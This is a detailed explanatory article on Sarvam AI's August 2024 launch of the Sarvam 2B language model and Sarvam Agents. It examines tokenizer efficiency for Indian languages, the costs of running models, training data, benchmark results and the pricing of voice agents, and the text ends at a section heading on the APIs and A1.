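# Pratyush Kumar and Sarvam's August 2024 launch of Sarvam 2B and Sarvam Agents

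## The launch of 13 August 2024 and the case for small models

Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, builds artificial intelligence for Indian languages. Pratyush Kumar, a computer scientist, and Vivek Raghavan, an engineer who had worked on India's national identity system, founded it in August 2023. On 13 August 2024, they presented five products: Sarvam 2B, a language model with two billion parameters; Sarvam Agents, voice software that deals with a business's customers over the telephone, WhatsApp or an app; Shuka 1.0, a model that takes in spoken Indian languages and answers in text; a set of speech, translation and document-reading models that developers can call from their own programs through an API; and A1, a drafting and research tool for lawyers.

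When it launched the products, Sarvam argued in its press release, *Sarvam Launches Revolutionary Full-Stack Generative AI Platform for India* (2024), among other things, that India needs small models that developers can adapt to particular jobs. Leading laboratories elsewhere were competing to build larger models. A major reason Sarvam favoured small ones was the cost of running a language model in Hindi or Tamil.

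### Tokens, parameters and cost

A language model produces text by predicting one token at a time. A component called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. For each prediction, the model runs a long calculation with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. The total amount of computation grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

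Tokenizers built mostly on English text are inefficient for Indian languages. They have few entries for Hindi words, for example, and break them into fragments. This raises the tokenizer's fertility, the average number of tokens it uses per word, which engineers use to judge it. Sarvam AI's *OpenHathi Series* (2023) reported that the tokenizers of OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models used three to four times as many tokens for Hindi sentences as for English ones with similar content. A Hindi speaker therefore costs more to serve than an English speaker, whatever the size of the model.

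Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which can only continue the text a user gives it. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further on examples, to make it follow instructions or do a particular job. A model has open weights if the company publishes its parameters for download, though the company may still limit how people use them. Sarvam described Sarvam 2B as open source, but McKay reported on launch day that commercial users needed the company's explicit permission (*Sarvam AI Launches Open-Weights Sarvam-2B Model and Suite of AI Products*).

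### The founders and OpenHathi

Kumar received a doctorate from ETH Zurich in 2014 and joined IBM Research the next year, according to NDTV's *Meet Pratyush Kumar, Co-Brain Of Sarvam AI That Claims To Outperform Gemini* (2026). Kumar then spent two years at Microsoft Research, and taught at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras from 2018 to 2021. While there, Kumar co-founded AI4Bharat, a research lab that publishes free datasets, models and benchmarks for Indian languages. The lab supplied about 80 per cent of the data behind Bhashini, the government's programme for offering digital services in local languages, according to a TIME figure cited in People Matters' *Why IIT's Mitesh Khapra stands with Musk and Altman on TIME's AI*.

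Raghavan came from chip design. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, bought two companies he founded. He then volunteered on Aadhaar, India's national identity system, where Analytics India Magazine gives his posts as chief product manager and biometric architect. He later mentored AI4Bharat while working for the EkStep Foundation. ML Anthology's *Kumar, Pratyush* lists IndicTrans2 (2023), a translation model for all 22 languages that India's constitution recognises, with both founders as co-authors.

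In December 2023 the new company announced $41 million of funding. Some reports describe the whole sum as a Series A round, but *Indian Generative AI Startup Sarvam AI Raises $41M* (2023) says it combined a seed round, co-led by the venture firms Lightspeed and Peak XV Partners, with a Series A led by Lightspeed. Khosla Ventures also invested. In the funding announcement, Kumar called the race towards more powerful AI "both an exciting and divisive one". The founders had chosen the name Sarvam, Sanskrit for "all", because they meant to focus on making the technology accessible to everyone.

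OpenHathi followed within days. Sarvam had made it by adding Hindi to Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta had released for download. Kumar told Analytics India Magazine that the team chose the best-known model to show that one could add an Indian language to it.

The engineers began with the tokenizer. They trained a new one on 100,000 Hindi documents and merged its 16,000 entries with Llama's 32,000, after which about 70 per cent of Hindi words were no longer split into pieces. Next they taught the model to translate. They took 1.25 billion tokens of original text in each language, translated them with IndicTrans2, and trained the model to recover the original from the machine translation, so that it was never trained to produce stilted machine-translated prose. They then needed to teach the model about the world in Hindi, but Hindi Wikipedia had only some 150,000 articles,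 around 2 per cent of the English number. So they translated English articles and trained the model on text that alternated between the two languages sentence by sentence. In an early test this worked better than training on five times as many tokens in one language. In both stages the team trained only a small set of added parameters, to protect the model's English.

The download was a base model. On its page, *OpenHathi 7B Hi v0.1 Base*, Sarvam AI told users to fine-tune it before doing anything else.

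### The event and its guests

Eight months later Sarvam held its product launch in Bengaluru. Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the software company Infosys and first chairman of the authority that runs Aadhaar, and Vishal Dhupar, who manages the chip maker Nvidia's business in South Asia, attended in person. Telecomlive's *Sarvam launches GenAI platform for India* lists others who sent messages: the investor Vinod Khosla, Aadhaar's former chief architect Pramod Varma, Shivnath Thukral of Meta, and Sunil Gupta, head of the data-centre company Yotta. Rai reports in *Cheap AI voice bots are suddenly everywhere in India* that executives from Google DeepMind and Microsoft also attended.

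Few of these people were neutral. Khosla's firm had invested in Sarvam, and McKay names Nvidia, Yotta, Microsoft's cloud and Google's cloud as the company's technology partners. Nilekani had an older connection, and in the OpenHathi post Sarvam AI had thanked him and the EkStep Foundation for "setting us on this journey".

Nilekani made the case for small models most plainly that day. "We need to have frugal innovation in AI in India," he said, according to Elets News Network's *Sarvam AI Launches Enterprise-Focused GenAI Services* (2024). In The Hindu's *Frugal engineering can make AI cost-effective for India*, he urged the country to use "much smaller, targeted, more secure, cost-effective AI models" instead of frontier models, the largest and most capable of the day. He expected India to become the world's capital of AI use, with the value coming from everyday applications. On another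 occasion, he said each run of a model should cost as little as one rupee, according to The Hindu's *AI turning out harder to implement at scale than thought*.

### Four ideas in the announcement

Sarvam argued that AI for India should work by voice and in the country's many languages, using small, efficient models that developers can customise. The company also wanted AI to include agents that carry out tasks as well as give information. Finally, it said AI should respect India's sovereignty, by which it meant keeping data inside the country and obeying Indian law.

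These ideas support one another. Someone who reads with difficulty can still talk to a machine, but a typical voice system needs one model to turn the caller's speech into text and another to turn the reply into speech. Paying for both leaves less money for the language model in between. A small model has its best chance at a narrow job, such as powering an agent that only takes bookings. An organisation can also run a small model on modest machines of its own, so it can keep its data on site. Later in 2024, Sarvam said it was working with the Aadhaar authority on a system of this kind for the authority's own premises, as Outlook Business' *Changemakers 2024* reported.

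Sovereignty in this sense allowed for foreign technology. Sarvam built Shuka on a Llama model, and two of its cloud partners were American. In January 2024 Raghavan had told The Hindu, in *You can't be using OpenAI's GPT-4 to scale this tech* (2024), that Indians should use models from anywhere but should also know how to build one.

The announcement presents the small-model idea as the company's view. It quotes Kumar on access for every Indian, whatever their language or income, while Raghavan had made the case about cost in public. This distinction matters because, as Mishra (2026) reported in *Don't slot India as Small Language Model nation*, by February 2026 Kumar was objecting to the picture of India as a "small language model country".

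### How the small-model argument works

The case for small models starts from a limit on price. According to *Sarvam's Mission to Build a UPI for AI* (2023), by their investor Peak XV, the founders liked to ask how they could deliver "$10 worth of AI value to 500 million Indians by 2030". (UPI is India's instant-payment system.) Ten dollars was about 840 rupees in August 2024. Spread over one conversation a day for a year, that comes to roughly 2.30 rupees a conversation, and the service has to cost less than that to run. Raghavan made the same point from the supplier's side when he told The Hindu that "you can't be using GPT-4" at scale within Indian cost structures.

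A rough sum shows where the savings could come from:

running cost = conversations × words per conversation × tokens per word × parameters used per token × price of the arithmetic

A developer has little control over how much people talk or what chips cost, but can reduce the tokens per word and the number of parameters, and these reductions multiply. Replacing a model of 70 billion parameters with one of two billion cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of 35. If the new tokenizer also needs a third as many tokens, total arithmetic falls by a factor of about 105. Bills still fall, but by less, because memory, idle machines and telephone lines also cost money.

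Specialising a model also costs money, so whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on volume. If collecting the data, fine-tuning and testing cost five million rupees, and the small model then saved half a rupee per conversation, it would take ten million conversations to recover the cost. A bank or a telephone company might reach that number quickly. A clinic with a thousand calls a month never would, and would do better to rent a large general model. Raghavan accepted in the same interview that OpenAI's models are the right choice for some uses.

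The case for small models also depends on the claim that, on a narrow task, a small model with the right fine-tuning can match a large general one. Sarvam had worked on specialised models before the launch. BloombergQuint's *UPI Moment For Compute, An Indian Fintech LLM, Sarvam's First Demo* describes one of them, Sesame, a model for financial services that Sarvam made with the company Setu. But the fullest evidence for the claim came from the OpenHathi tests.

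After fine-tuning for translation, the model beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in both directions between Hindi and English. It was slightly behind IndicTrans2 and Google Translate, both specialised systems, from Hindi to English. Sarvam also fine-tuned it to flag posts on sensitive topics for the social network Koo, and GPT-4, used as the judge, rated its answers above those of GPT-3.5 about 70 per cent of the time. On farmers' questions from the company KissanAI, it did better than GPT-3.5 in Hindi and worse in English.

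OpenHathi did less well outside narrow tasks. On a Hindi translation of MT-Bench, a set of varied questions for chatbots, it beat GPT-3.5 only 12 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent when it wrote its answer in English first and then in Hindi. It also did poorly at answering questions about a given passage, because it declined many that the passage did answer. This weakens the case for small models, since answering questions from a company's documents is the sort of limited job a business would want done. Sarvam ran these tests itself, in one Indian language, and several of them used another AI model as the judge. OpenHathi had seven billion parameters, more than three times as many as Sarvam 2B, so the smaller model would need its own tests to show that it could match OpenHathi's successes.

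The argument also depends on the task staying narrow. But a customer who calls to move an appointment may ask about a refund halfway through, and a model fine-tuned on appointments can fail on that question where a general model would not. If a person then has to take over the call, that person's wage can cancel the savings from many automated calls.

The calculation above favours small models only while large ones stay expensive to run. A very large model can be fairly cheap to run if it uses a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. But Tanuj Bhojwani, who heads the community People+AI, told Outlook Business that the big companies would raise their prices, in dollars, once they needed to recover their investment. Two years after the launch, Shaastra's *Why AI is thinking small* (2026) gave this view some support, reporting that large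 models were becoming costlier to run and specialised ones were gaining ground. It also described a risk unrelated to price. In June 2026 the United States ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos and Fable models, which set off a debate in India about relying on foreign suppliers at all.

Even if every assumption holds, the argument only favours running a small model, not training one in India from scratch. Pandey's *Is Sarvam 2B Good Enough for Indian AI Developers?* reported that Raghavan himself placed Sarvam 2B alongside Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma. The Financial Times' *AI industry races to adapt chatbots to India's many languages* reported that Microsoft's research centre in Bengaluru was working on "tiny" models that could run on a phone. Raghavan wanted to build at home because he considered the technology too important for Indians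 not to understand it "from top to bottom". Training from scratch also lets a team choose the tokenizer and the mix of languages before training begins, whereas OpenHathi's engineers had to fit Hindi into a model that Meta had designed around English.

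## Sarvam 2B: tokenizer, training data and test results

Sarvam designed its own tokenizer for the ten Indian languages that Sarvam 2B supports: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. The tokenizer performed roughly as Sarvam promised. The model is harder to judge, because the company first released it half-trained and later reported much better test results than outsiders found.

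### Why Indian scripts break into so many tokens

Engineers build many tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. A program starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair that most often appears side by side in a large sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a single token, and repeats the process tens of thousands of times. If the sample is mostly English, nearly all the new tokens will be pieces of English. Abhishek Upperwal, founder of the Indian company Soket AI Labs, said in Analytics India Magazine's *Soket AI Labs Becomes the First Indian Startup to Build Solutions* that the dominant language in a mixed sample compresses best and the others compress badly.

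Text takes even more tokens when the tokenizer's vocabulary leaves out a script altogether. Computers usually store an Odia or Telugu character as three bytes, compared with one for an English letter. A tokenizer with no entry for a character typically uses one token for each byte, so the character takes three tokens. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) documents this in the French company Mistral's tokenizer, which Sarvam later used for a model called Sarvam-M. None of the 131,000 entries in its vocabulary are from the Odia script, so an Odia word takes 18.18 tokens on average.

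The remedy is to include the scripts in the tokenizer's vocabulary. *BHARATI* (2026) compares successive versions of one tokenizer, each with 32,000 entries. Across seven languages, the tokenizer averaged about 10.6 tokens per word when Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam still fell back on bytes, and 1.90 once the vocabulary covered those scripts. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes another Indian model, whose developers entered every character of the scripts by hand before training their tokenizer so that rare ones were included.

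Even a tokenizer that covers the script can have trouble with long words, which Telugu and Tamil build from a stem and several endings. *PARAMANU* (Niyogi, Gaussier and Bhattacharya, 2024) gives the example of the Telugu verb *ādhārapaḍatāmu*, "we depend". Ordinary byte-pair encoding split it into four pieces, while the paper's own tokenizer, which has extra entries for common stems and endings, split it into two.

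Sarvam published its tokenizer's fertility on the model card, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-1-v0.5*, beside that of Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. These are some of the rows, in tokens per word:

| Language | Sarvam 2B | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.40 | 2.67 | 1.96 | 1.65 |
| Bengali | 2.07 | 8.02 | 3.72 | 2.34 |
| Tamil | 2.17 | 12.39 | 4.19 | 3.17 |
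| Telugu | 2.14 | 13.30 | 4.57 | 3.06 |
| Malayalam | 2.85 | 16.26 | 5.88 | 3.52 |
| Odia | 2.35 | 16.84 | 6.87 | 6.83 |
| English | 1.43 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

The averages Sarvam printed under its table do not match the rows. For Llama 3.1 it gave 9.34, but the simple mean of all eleven languages is 9.80. The rows themselves look sound. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* reports 16.78 for Llama 3.1 in Odia and 1.24 in English, almost the same as Sarvam's figures. LingoIITGN, which makes a rival model, reports 1.38 for Sarvam 2B in Hindi in its *Model Card for Ganga-1b*.

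That card also has two lower Hindi scores: 1.12 for Ganga-1B and 1.27 for BLOOM, an older multilingual model. Sarvam compared its tokenizer only with those of the big American companies, which its customers were most likely to be using. The gap with GPT-4o was already modest in Hindi and Bengali. Google's tokenizer later improved too. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* quotes Kumar praising Gemma for splitting Indian text into fewer tokens.

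### How much computing this saves

In the formula given earlier, the computing needed per word depends on the number of parameters times fertility. Despite its name, Sarvam 2B has about 2.5 billion parameters. Sarvam AI's *sarvam-0.5* (2024), a second page for the same download, gives the number as 2.51 billion. The weight files listed there confirm this, since they total about 5.02 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

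The table below multiplies billions of parameters by tokens per word, taking Gemma 2 2B at its actual size of about 2.6 billion:

| Language | Sarvam 2B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.5 | 5.1 | 21.4 |
| Telugu | 5.4 | 11.9 | 106.4 |
| English | 3.6 | 3.2 | 9.9 |

Sarvam 2B needs about a sixth as much computation as Llama 3.1 8B in Hindi, and about a twentieth as much in Telugu. In Hindi, most of the reduction comes from the model's smaller size, which cuts computation by a factor of 3.2, while the tokenizer cuts it by a factor of 1.9. In Telugu, the tokenizer matters more, cutting computation by a factor of 6.2.

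Gemma 2 2B is the better comparison for anyone who has already decided on a small model. Sarvam 2B needs only about a third less computing than Gemma in Hindi and less than half as much in Telugu, but about 12 per cent more in English. A company whose customers speak mostly Hindi and English would therefore gain much less from the tokenizer than one serving Andhra Pradesh or Kerala.

Lower fertility also makes replies faster, which matters on a telephone call, because a model produces its tokens one after another. It lets more text fit into a fixed window too. A window of 8,192 tokens holds about 3,800 words of Telugu at Sarvam 2B's fertility and about 600 at Llama's. These benefits don't help if the small model gives worse answers.

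### The announcement and the download

In its launch announcement, Sarvam AI called Sarvam 2B open source and said it was trained from scratch on an internal dataset of 4 trillion tokens. The version developers could download that week was a base model checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, after 2 trillion tokens. Sarvam disclosed this on the model card, where it promised the finished version "soon", along with test results. McKay also reported the 2 trillion figure on launch day.

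"Open source" was the more misleading phrase, and Sarvam 2B is better described as an open-weights model. By the usual definition, an open-source licence lets anyone use the software for any purpose, including business, but Sarvam 2B's licence limits commercial use. Hugging Face, which hosts the download, lists the licence only as "other". *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) records a custom "Sarvam AI Research license" for the finished model as well.

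Sarvam seems to have adapted its licence from one of Mistral's. The first version defined Sarvam AI as a French company, with Mistral's Paris address, and sent disputes to the courts of Paris. This was awkward for a company that was promoting sovereignty. A Sarvam contributor, rahular, then changed these details to Bengaluru and Indian law in *Update LICENSE.md*. Sarvam has since published a far larger model, *sarvam-105b* (2026), under the more generous Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use.

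The announcement also presented Sarvam 2B as India's first open-source foundational model of its kind. At least two Indian models trained from scratch were already available under Apache 2.0. One was Pragna-1B, a model with 1.25 billion parameters that Soket released in May 2024. Soket AI Labs' *Pragna-1b* lists the model's languages as Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and English. Soket had first tried to adapt TinyLlama, a small English model, but this worked less well than Upperwal had expected, so the team trained its own model on 150 billion tokens. Another was Ganga-1B, a mainly Hindi model from the Indian Institute of Technology in Gandhinagar, which was public by 2 July 2024, according to the edit history of Lingo Research Group's *ganga-1b*. Niyogi and colleagues had begun publishing work on small Indian-language models in January, though under a non-commercial licence.

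Analytics India Magazine's *Soket AI Labs Unveils Pragna-1B Multilingual Indic Language Model* had already introduced Pragna as India's first open-source multilingual model. Sarvam's fuller claim was to be the first Indian company to train a model from scratch on 4 trillion tokens, using computers in India and handling ten Indian languages efficiently. That may well be true, but it depends on those qualifications, and in August the training was only half done. Sarvam 2B's main novelty was its scale, since even the unfinished checkpoint had been trained on more than 13 times as many tokens as Pragna.

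### Two trillion tokens of Indian text

Sarvam planned to train the finished model on 2 trillion tokens each of English and Indic text. Niyogi and colleagues criticise this approach, arguing that models trained on so much English still struggle to write good text in Indian languages. They trained a separate small model for each language instead. The counterargument is that English offers far more material to learn from, especially on technical subjects.

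Indian-language text is scarce. Vaidya and colleagues report that Hindi makes up about 0.2 per cent of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and that the Indian languages together make up less than 0.5 per cent. Sarvam made up the shortfall with synthetic text, meaning text that other models write or translate. In *Sarvam 1*, its post on the finished model, the company calls the Indic half of the data Sarvam-2T. Hindi accounts for about 20 per cent of it, and the other nine languages share the rest almost equally, at around 180 billion tokens each. Sarvam is unlikely to have found that much Odia on the web, so most of the Odia is probably synthetic.

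Sarvam did not explain in the post how it generated the text. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes one such process, which the Indian company Krutrim used to create a synthetic corpus of 540 billion tokens. Krutrim's team wrote prompt templates and used them to generate documents designed to be factually grounded and varied in topic. They also turned collections of mathematics exercises into continuous text. Automatic filters then checked each document for language, fluency and bias.

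To show the quality of its corpus, Sarvam compared it with Sangraha, an open collection that consists mostly of web pages. Sarvam reported that its own documents were twice as long on average, and that its corpus had three times as many high-quality samples and eight times the concentration of scientific and technical material. These are Sarvam's own measurements. One of the samples it chose to display, a Hindi passage on algebra, mistakenly calls symmetric polynomials "equivalent" when defining them, then uses the correct word in the next sentence. Such mistakes are typical of machine translation, and a model trained on a great many of them may repeat them.

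The company also estimated that its 2 trillion Indic tokens were equivalent to 6 to 8 trillion from other popular tokenizers, because each of its tokens carries more text. This is a reasonable estimate of the amount of text, given the fertility table, but the model did not necessarily learn three or four times as much. For instance, if Sarvam translated the same documents into ten languages, the corpus would contain far fewer different facts than its length suggests.

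Sarvam trained the model on Nvidia H100 chips in Yotta's Shakti Cloud. Training the finished version took five days on 1,024 chips, or about 123,000 chip-hours. Soket had used about 8,000 chip-hours on an older Nvidia chip to train Pragna.

### Sarvam-1 and the company's own tests

Sarvam released the finished model in October 2024 as Sarvam-1. Yotta (2024) announced it as India's first open-source foundational model, repeating the August claim although the licence was still restrictive. The tokenizer may have improved since August. Sarvam reported 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word in every supported language, whereas the August tokenizer needed 2.85 in Malayalam. The tokenizer file in Sarvam AI's *sarvam-1* is also larger than the earlier one.

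The test results that Sarvam had promised in August arrived with this version. It translated several well-known English tests into the ten languages: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects; ARC-Challenge, on school science; TriviaQA, on general knowledge; and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. It also used Flores, a test of translation from English, and XQuAD, in which the model answers questions about a passage. The average scores for the Indian languages were:

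| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Sarvam-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.86 | 33.39 | 38.30 | 44.44 |
| ARC-Challenge | 30.45 | 36.50 | 45.00 | 58.50 |
| TriviaQA | 40.58 | 46.00 | 61.47 | 90.62 |
| BoolQ | 57.87 | 64.39 | 68.20 | 80.68 |
| Flores | 26.62 | 27.14 | 34.23 | 39.83 |
| XQuAD | 32.49 | 41.69 | 44.04 | 41.58 |

On the first five tests, Sarvam-1 beat a model three times its size, in some cases by a wide margin. Its TriviaQA score should be read with care because Sarvam made the test multiple choice by adding three random wrong answers, which are often easy to rule out. All four models had the same advantage, so this does not explain Sarvam-1's lead. On Hindi translation, Sarvam-1 scored lower than both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 37.52 against about 44.8 for each of them.

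Sarvam 2B was also weak on XQuAD. Sarvam wrote that the model outperformed Llama 3.2 3B on this test, but in Sarvam's own table it scored a tenth of a point lower. OpenHathi had struggled with the same kind of task.

These are the scores as Sarvam updated them on 8 November, after merging several versions of the model and adding annealing, a final training stage in which developers adjust the model in progressively smaller steps, often using specially selected data.

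Sarvam also fine-tuned the model to translate from English into Indian languages. The company reported quality comparable to Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, at four to six times their speed. This speedup is close to the sixfold saving calculated above for Hindi, but well below the twentyfold saving for Telugu. Real speed also depends on factors such as how fast a chip can fetch data from memory.

### What other people found

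Niyogi and colleagues compared a two-billion-parameter Sarvam model with their own much smaller ones, which they trained on a single chip for less than $1,000. They list the Sarvam model with 4 trillion training tokens, so it was probably the finished version. It beat their base models in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, but one with 108 million parameters matched its score of 25.22 in Bengali, and one with 208 million scored slightly higher in Marathi.

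The Ganga team measured several models' perplexity on Hindi text from Sangraha. Perplexity is lower when a model is less uncertain about the next token. Sarvam 2B scored 10.31, against 25.73 for OpenHathi and 31.01 for Google's first Gemma 2B. Perplexities from different tokenizers are not strictly comparable, but correcting for this would widen Sarvam's lead over Gemma, which uses more tokens for each word.

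It did far worse on exam questions. Devane, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *BHASHABENCH V1*, collected 74,166 questions from more than 40 Indian government and professional exams in agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda, India's traditional medicine. About 71 per cent are in English and the rest in Hindi. Most are multiple choice, and none has more than four options, so guessing should score about 25 per cent. The models saw no worked examples, and for the downloadable ones the team took whichever answer the model rated most probable. These are the averages of the four subject scores, in per cent:

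| Model | All questions | Hindi only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.7 | 32.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.3 | 28.8 |
| Param-1 | 34.7 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.7 | 28.3 |
| Sarvam-1 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| Sarvam 2B, August checkpoint | 27.1 | 26.0 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 26.2 | 25.8 |
| Guessing | about 25 | about 25 |

The August checkpoint scored about two points above guessing, and one point above a Google model roughly a tenth of its size. Devane and colleagues belong to BharatGen, the group that built Param-1, so their choice of subjects may have favoured their own model. Such a bias would not explain why Sarvam's models also trail Gemma and the Chinese model Qwen.

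Sarvam-1 beat Gemma 2 2B by 13 points on Sarvam's Hindi version of MMLU, 45.58 to 32.35, but surprisingly trailed it by about a point on the Hindi questions in BhashaBench. BhashaBench's exam questions are more specialised than MMLU's and were not translated by Sarvam, which may explain some of the difference. Another possibility is that Sarvam's synthetic data or its annealing stage included material that resembled the standard tests. In either case, the company's scores are a poor guide to how the model would do on unfamiliar questions.

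The August checkpoint scored only 27.7 per cent on agriculture in BhashaBench, so a company that wanted to turn it into an adviser for farmers would have had to supply nearly all the farming knowledge itself. BhashaBench does not measure what a small model can do after fine-tuning, and Sarvam's translation result is better evidence of that.

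## Sarvam Agents, the speech models and the APIs

No published evidence shows that Sarvam Agents ran on Sarvam 2B, so the model's weak exam results may have little bearing on the agents. Sarvam disclosed more about the agents' speech models.

### A call about a dental problem

According to the Times of India's *Here’s a big leap into use of GenAI in Indian languages*, a reporter saw one agent handle a call on a healthcare company's phone line. The agent greeted the caller in Hindi, and the caller described a dental problem in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. The agent understood every question, handled interruptions, replied without noticeable delay and booked a doctor's appointment for the date the caller wanted. This was a single demonstration, so it does not show how often real callers got their appointments.

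Sarvam did not publish the design of that agent, but many voice agents have the three stages that Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* describes. Suppose a caller asks in Hinglish to see the dentist tomorrow morning. A speech recognition model turns the sound into text. A language model processes the text, along with the conversation so far, the clinic's instructions and a list of actions it may take. It has no direct access to the clinic's diary, so it writes a structured request for tomorrow's free times. Ordinary software passes this to the booking system and brings back the answer. The language model writes a reply offering half past ten, and a speech synthesis model turns it into speech. If the caller accepts, the language model writes a second request to reserve the slot. A careful developer makes the agent wait for the booking system's confirmation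 before telling the caller the appointment is made.

Sarvam AI's *Run-time*, a guide to the current product, describes the same loop. The 2024 agents probably worked much the same way, since Sarvam said at the launch that it had built them with its speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis models.

### Which language model chose the replies?

Sarvam did not say at the launch which language models the agents used. Amit Raja Naik of Analytics India Magazine reported that Raghavan said the agents used several language models developed in-house, which could have included Sarvam 2B. But according to Meta's *Enlisting Llama in India’s first open source audio language model* (2025), Sarvam used Llama to develop its voice agents for businesses. Both accounts can be true if Sarvam fine-tuned Llama models and counted the results as in-house models.

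The Sarvam 2B checkpoint released in August 2024 is unlikely to have powered the agents, because it was only a base model. Sarvam may have had a fine-tuned version, but the agents' low price is not evidence that Sarvam 2B made them cheap.

By 2026 the agents used a conversation-tuned version of Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model and other open-weight models, according to Sarvam AI's *Models*. The company still made a case for small models there, writing that a smaller, faster model with good supporting software often beats a bigger, slower one in live conversation.

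### Mixed speech and context

Hinglish is difficult for both speech recognition and speech synthesis. The recogniser has to pick out English words in Hindi sentences, often over a poor phone line. The synthesiser has to read text that switches between the two languages. One of Sarvam's samples is a bank message that gives a balance of ₹10,435.26 in English, then asks in Hindi whether the customer would like to open an "FD" (fixed deposit).

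Context can help when the sound is unclear. In one of Sarvam's launch examples, an agent asked whether something was in the bathroom, the bedroom or somewhere else. Without that question to go on, Saaras, Sarvam's recogniser, gave the caller's answer as "We are using it in the mushroom." With the question, it gave "washroom". In simplified form, a recogniser weighs two things:

score of a word = how well it fits the sound × how likely it is in context

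Suppose "mushroom" fits the sound twice as well, but "washroom" is 50 times as likely after a question about rooms. "Washroom" is then 25 times as likely to be the right word. The same method can cause mistakes when a caller says something unexpected, because it favours the expected answer. Sarvam gave only this example, and no error rates comparing Saaras with and without context.

An agent inside an app can also use what is on the screen. Raghavan told Naik that if a customer pressed a button to ask about an item, the agent would have the page as context, whereas a telephone call would start without any.

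### Interruptions and delay

An agent has to decide when the caller has finished speaking. The simplest method is to wait for a short silence, but a caller may pause to think halfway through a sentence. LiveKit, which makes software for live voice applications, recommends a model that predicts from the words so far whether the sentence is complete. The software also has to keep listening while the agent talks, so it can stop the agent as soon as the caller interrupts.

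Twilio measures delay from when the caller stops speaking to when they hear a reply. The wait for silence, the three models, the booking system and the telephone network can all add to it. Developers reduce it by streaming, in which each stage starts before the previous one has finished. For instance, the synthesiser can begin speaking the first few words while the language model is still writing the rest. Sarvam also runs all the models itself, close together, to avoid sending data between distant computers.

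### What a rupee a minute bought

Sarvam advertised the agents at a starting price of one rupee a minute. At that price, 10,000 four-minute calls would cost 40,000 rupees, or about $480 at the time. Rai reported that Sarvam had set the price to capture the market, so it may not have covered the company's costs.

The launch announcement did not list what the rupee included, so phone lines may have been extra. McKay lists Exotel, a telephony company, among Sarvam's launch partners. Sarvam AI's *Phone Numbers* explains that customers now either connect a line from such a company or rent numbers from Sarvam. Plivo's *Voice Pricing*, for example, lists calls within India at 0.38 rupees a minute. At that rate, 40,000 minutes would add 15,200 rupees, or 38 per cent, to the bill. A clinic would also have to pay someone to connect the agent to its booking system and take the calls the agent could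 not handle.

By November 2026 the starting price had tripled to three rupees a minute, according to Sarvam AI's *Voice Agents overview*, so the same 10,000 calls would cost 120,000 rupees. A four-minute call cost 4 rupees at launch and costs 12 at the new price, both above the budget of about 2.30 rupees a conversation in the small-model argument. At the 2024 exchange rate, ten dollars a year would pay for about 210 calls at the old price and 70 at the new one.

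Sarvam's API prices give an idea of where the money goes. Suppose that in a four-minute call the agent speaks about 1,600 characters, and the language model replies 16 times, each time reading 3,000 tokens and writing 50. At the pay-as-you-go rates in Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits*, the call would cost:

| Part of the call | Amount used | Price in rupees |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 4 minutes | 1.96 |
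| Speech synthesis, Bulbul v4 Flash | 1,600 characters | 3.20 |
| Language model, Sarvam 105B | 48,000 tokens read, 800 written | 0.50 |
| Total | | 5.66 |

The language model makes up only 9 per cent of this bill, so an even cheaper one would save little. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most expensive language model on the list, would cost 10.36 rupees for the same tokens, or roughly 2.50 if most of the repeated text qualified for Sarvam's discount on stored input. Avoiding the most expensive models therefore saves money, but larger savings beyond that have to come from speech. These are selling prices, and the one for Sarvam 105B is a temporary introductory offer, so Sarvam's own costs may be quite different.

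The agents are harder to compare with human staff. Sarvam AI's *Voice Agents* advertises a 55 per cent saving on customer support but does not name the client or give the original cost. A break-even calculation is more useful. The 10,000 calls amount to 667 hours of talking, which would occupy between five and six employees if each spent 120 hours a month on calls. At one rupee a minute, the agent is cheaper if each employee costs more than 7,200 rupees a month, including office space and supervision. At three rupees, the threshold is 21,600. Both figures leave out phone lines and assume that the agent completes every call.

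### The first clients

Sarvam had about 50 clients in August 2024, according to Rai, and the business news site Inc42 reported that some companies were already using the agents. One client was Sri Mandir, a devotional app with more than 10 million downloads from Google's Android store. With Sarvam's voice software, the app could guide people to particular rituals at different temples and explain how to ask for various blessings.

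Raghavan told Rai that GPT-4 or Claude would not work for Sri Mandir, because American companies lacked enough recordings of spoken Indian languages and regional accents. This is a good reason to use an Indian speech recogniser, but a weaker reason to use an Indian language model, because a developer could use Sarvam's recogniser to turn a worshipper's question into text and then send the text to GPT-4.

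### The APIs and A1

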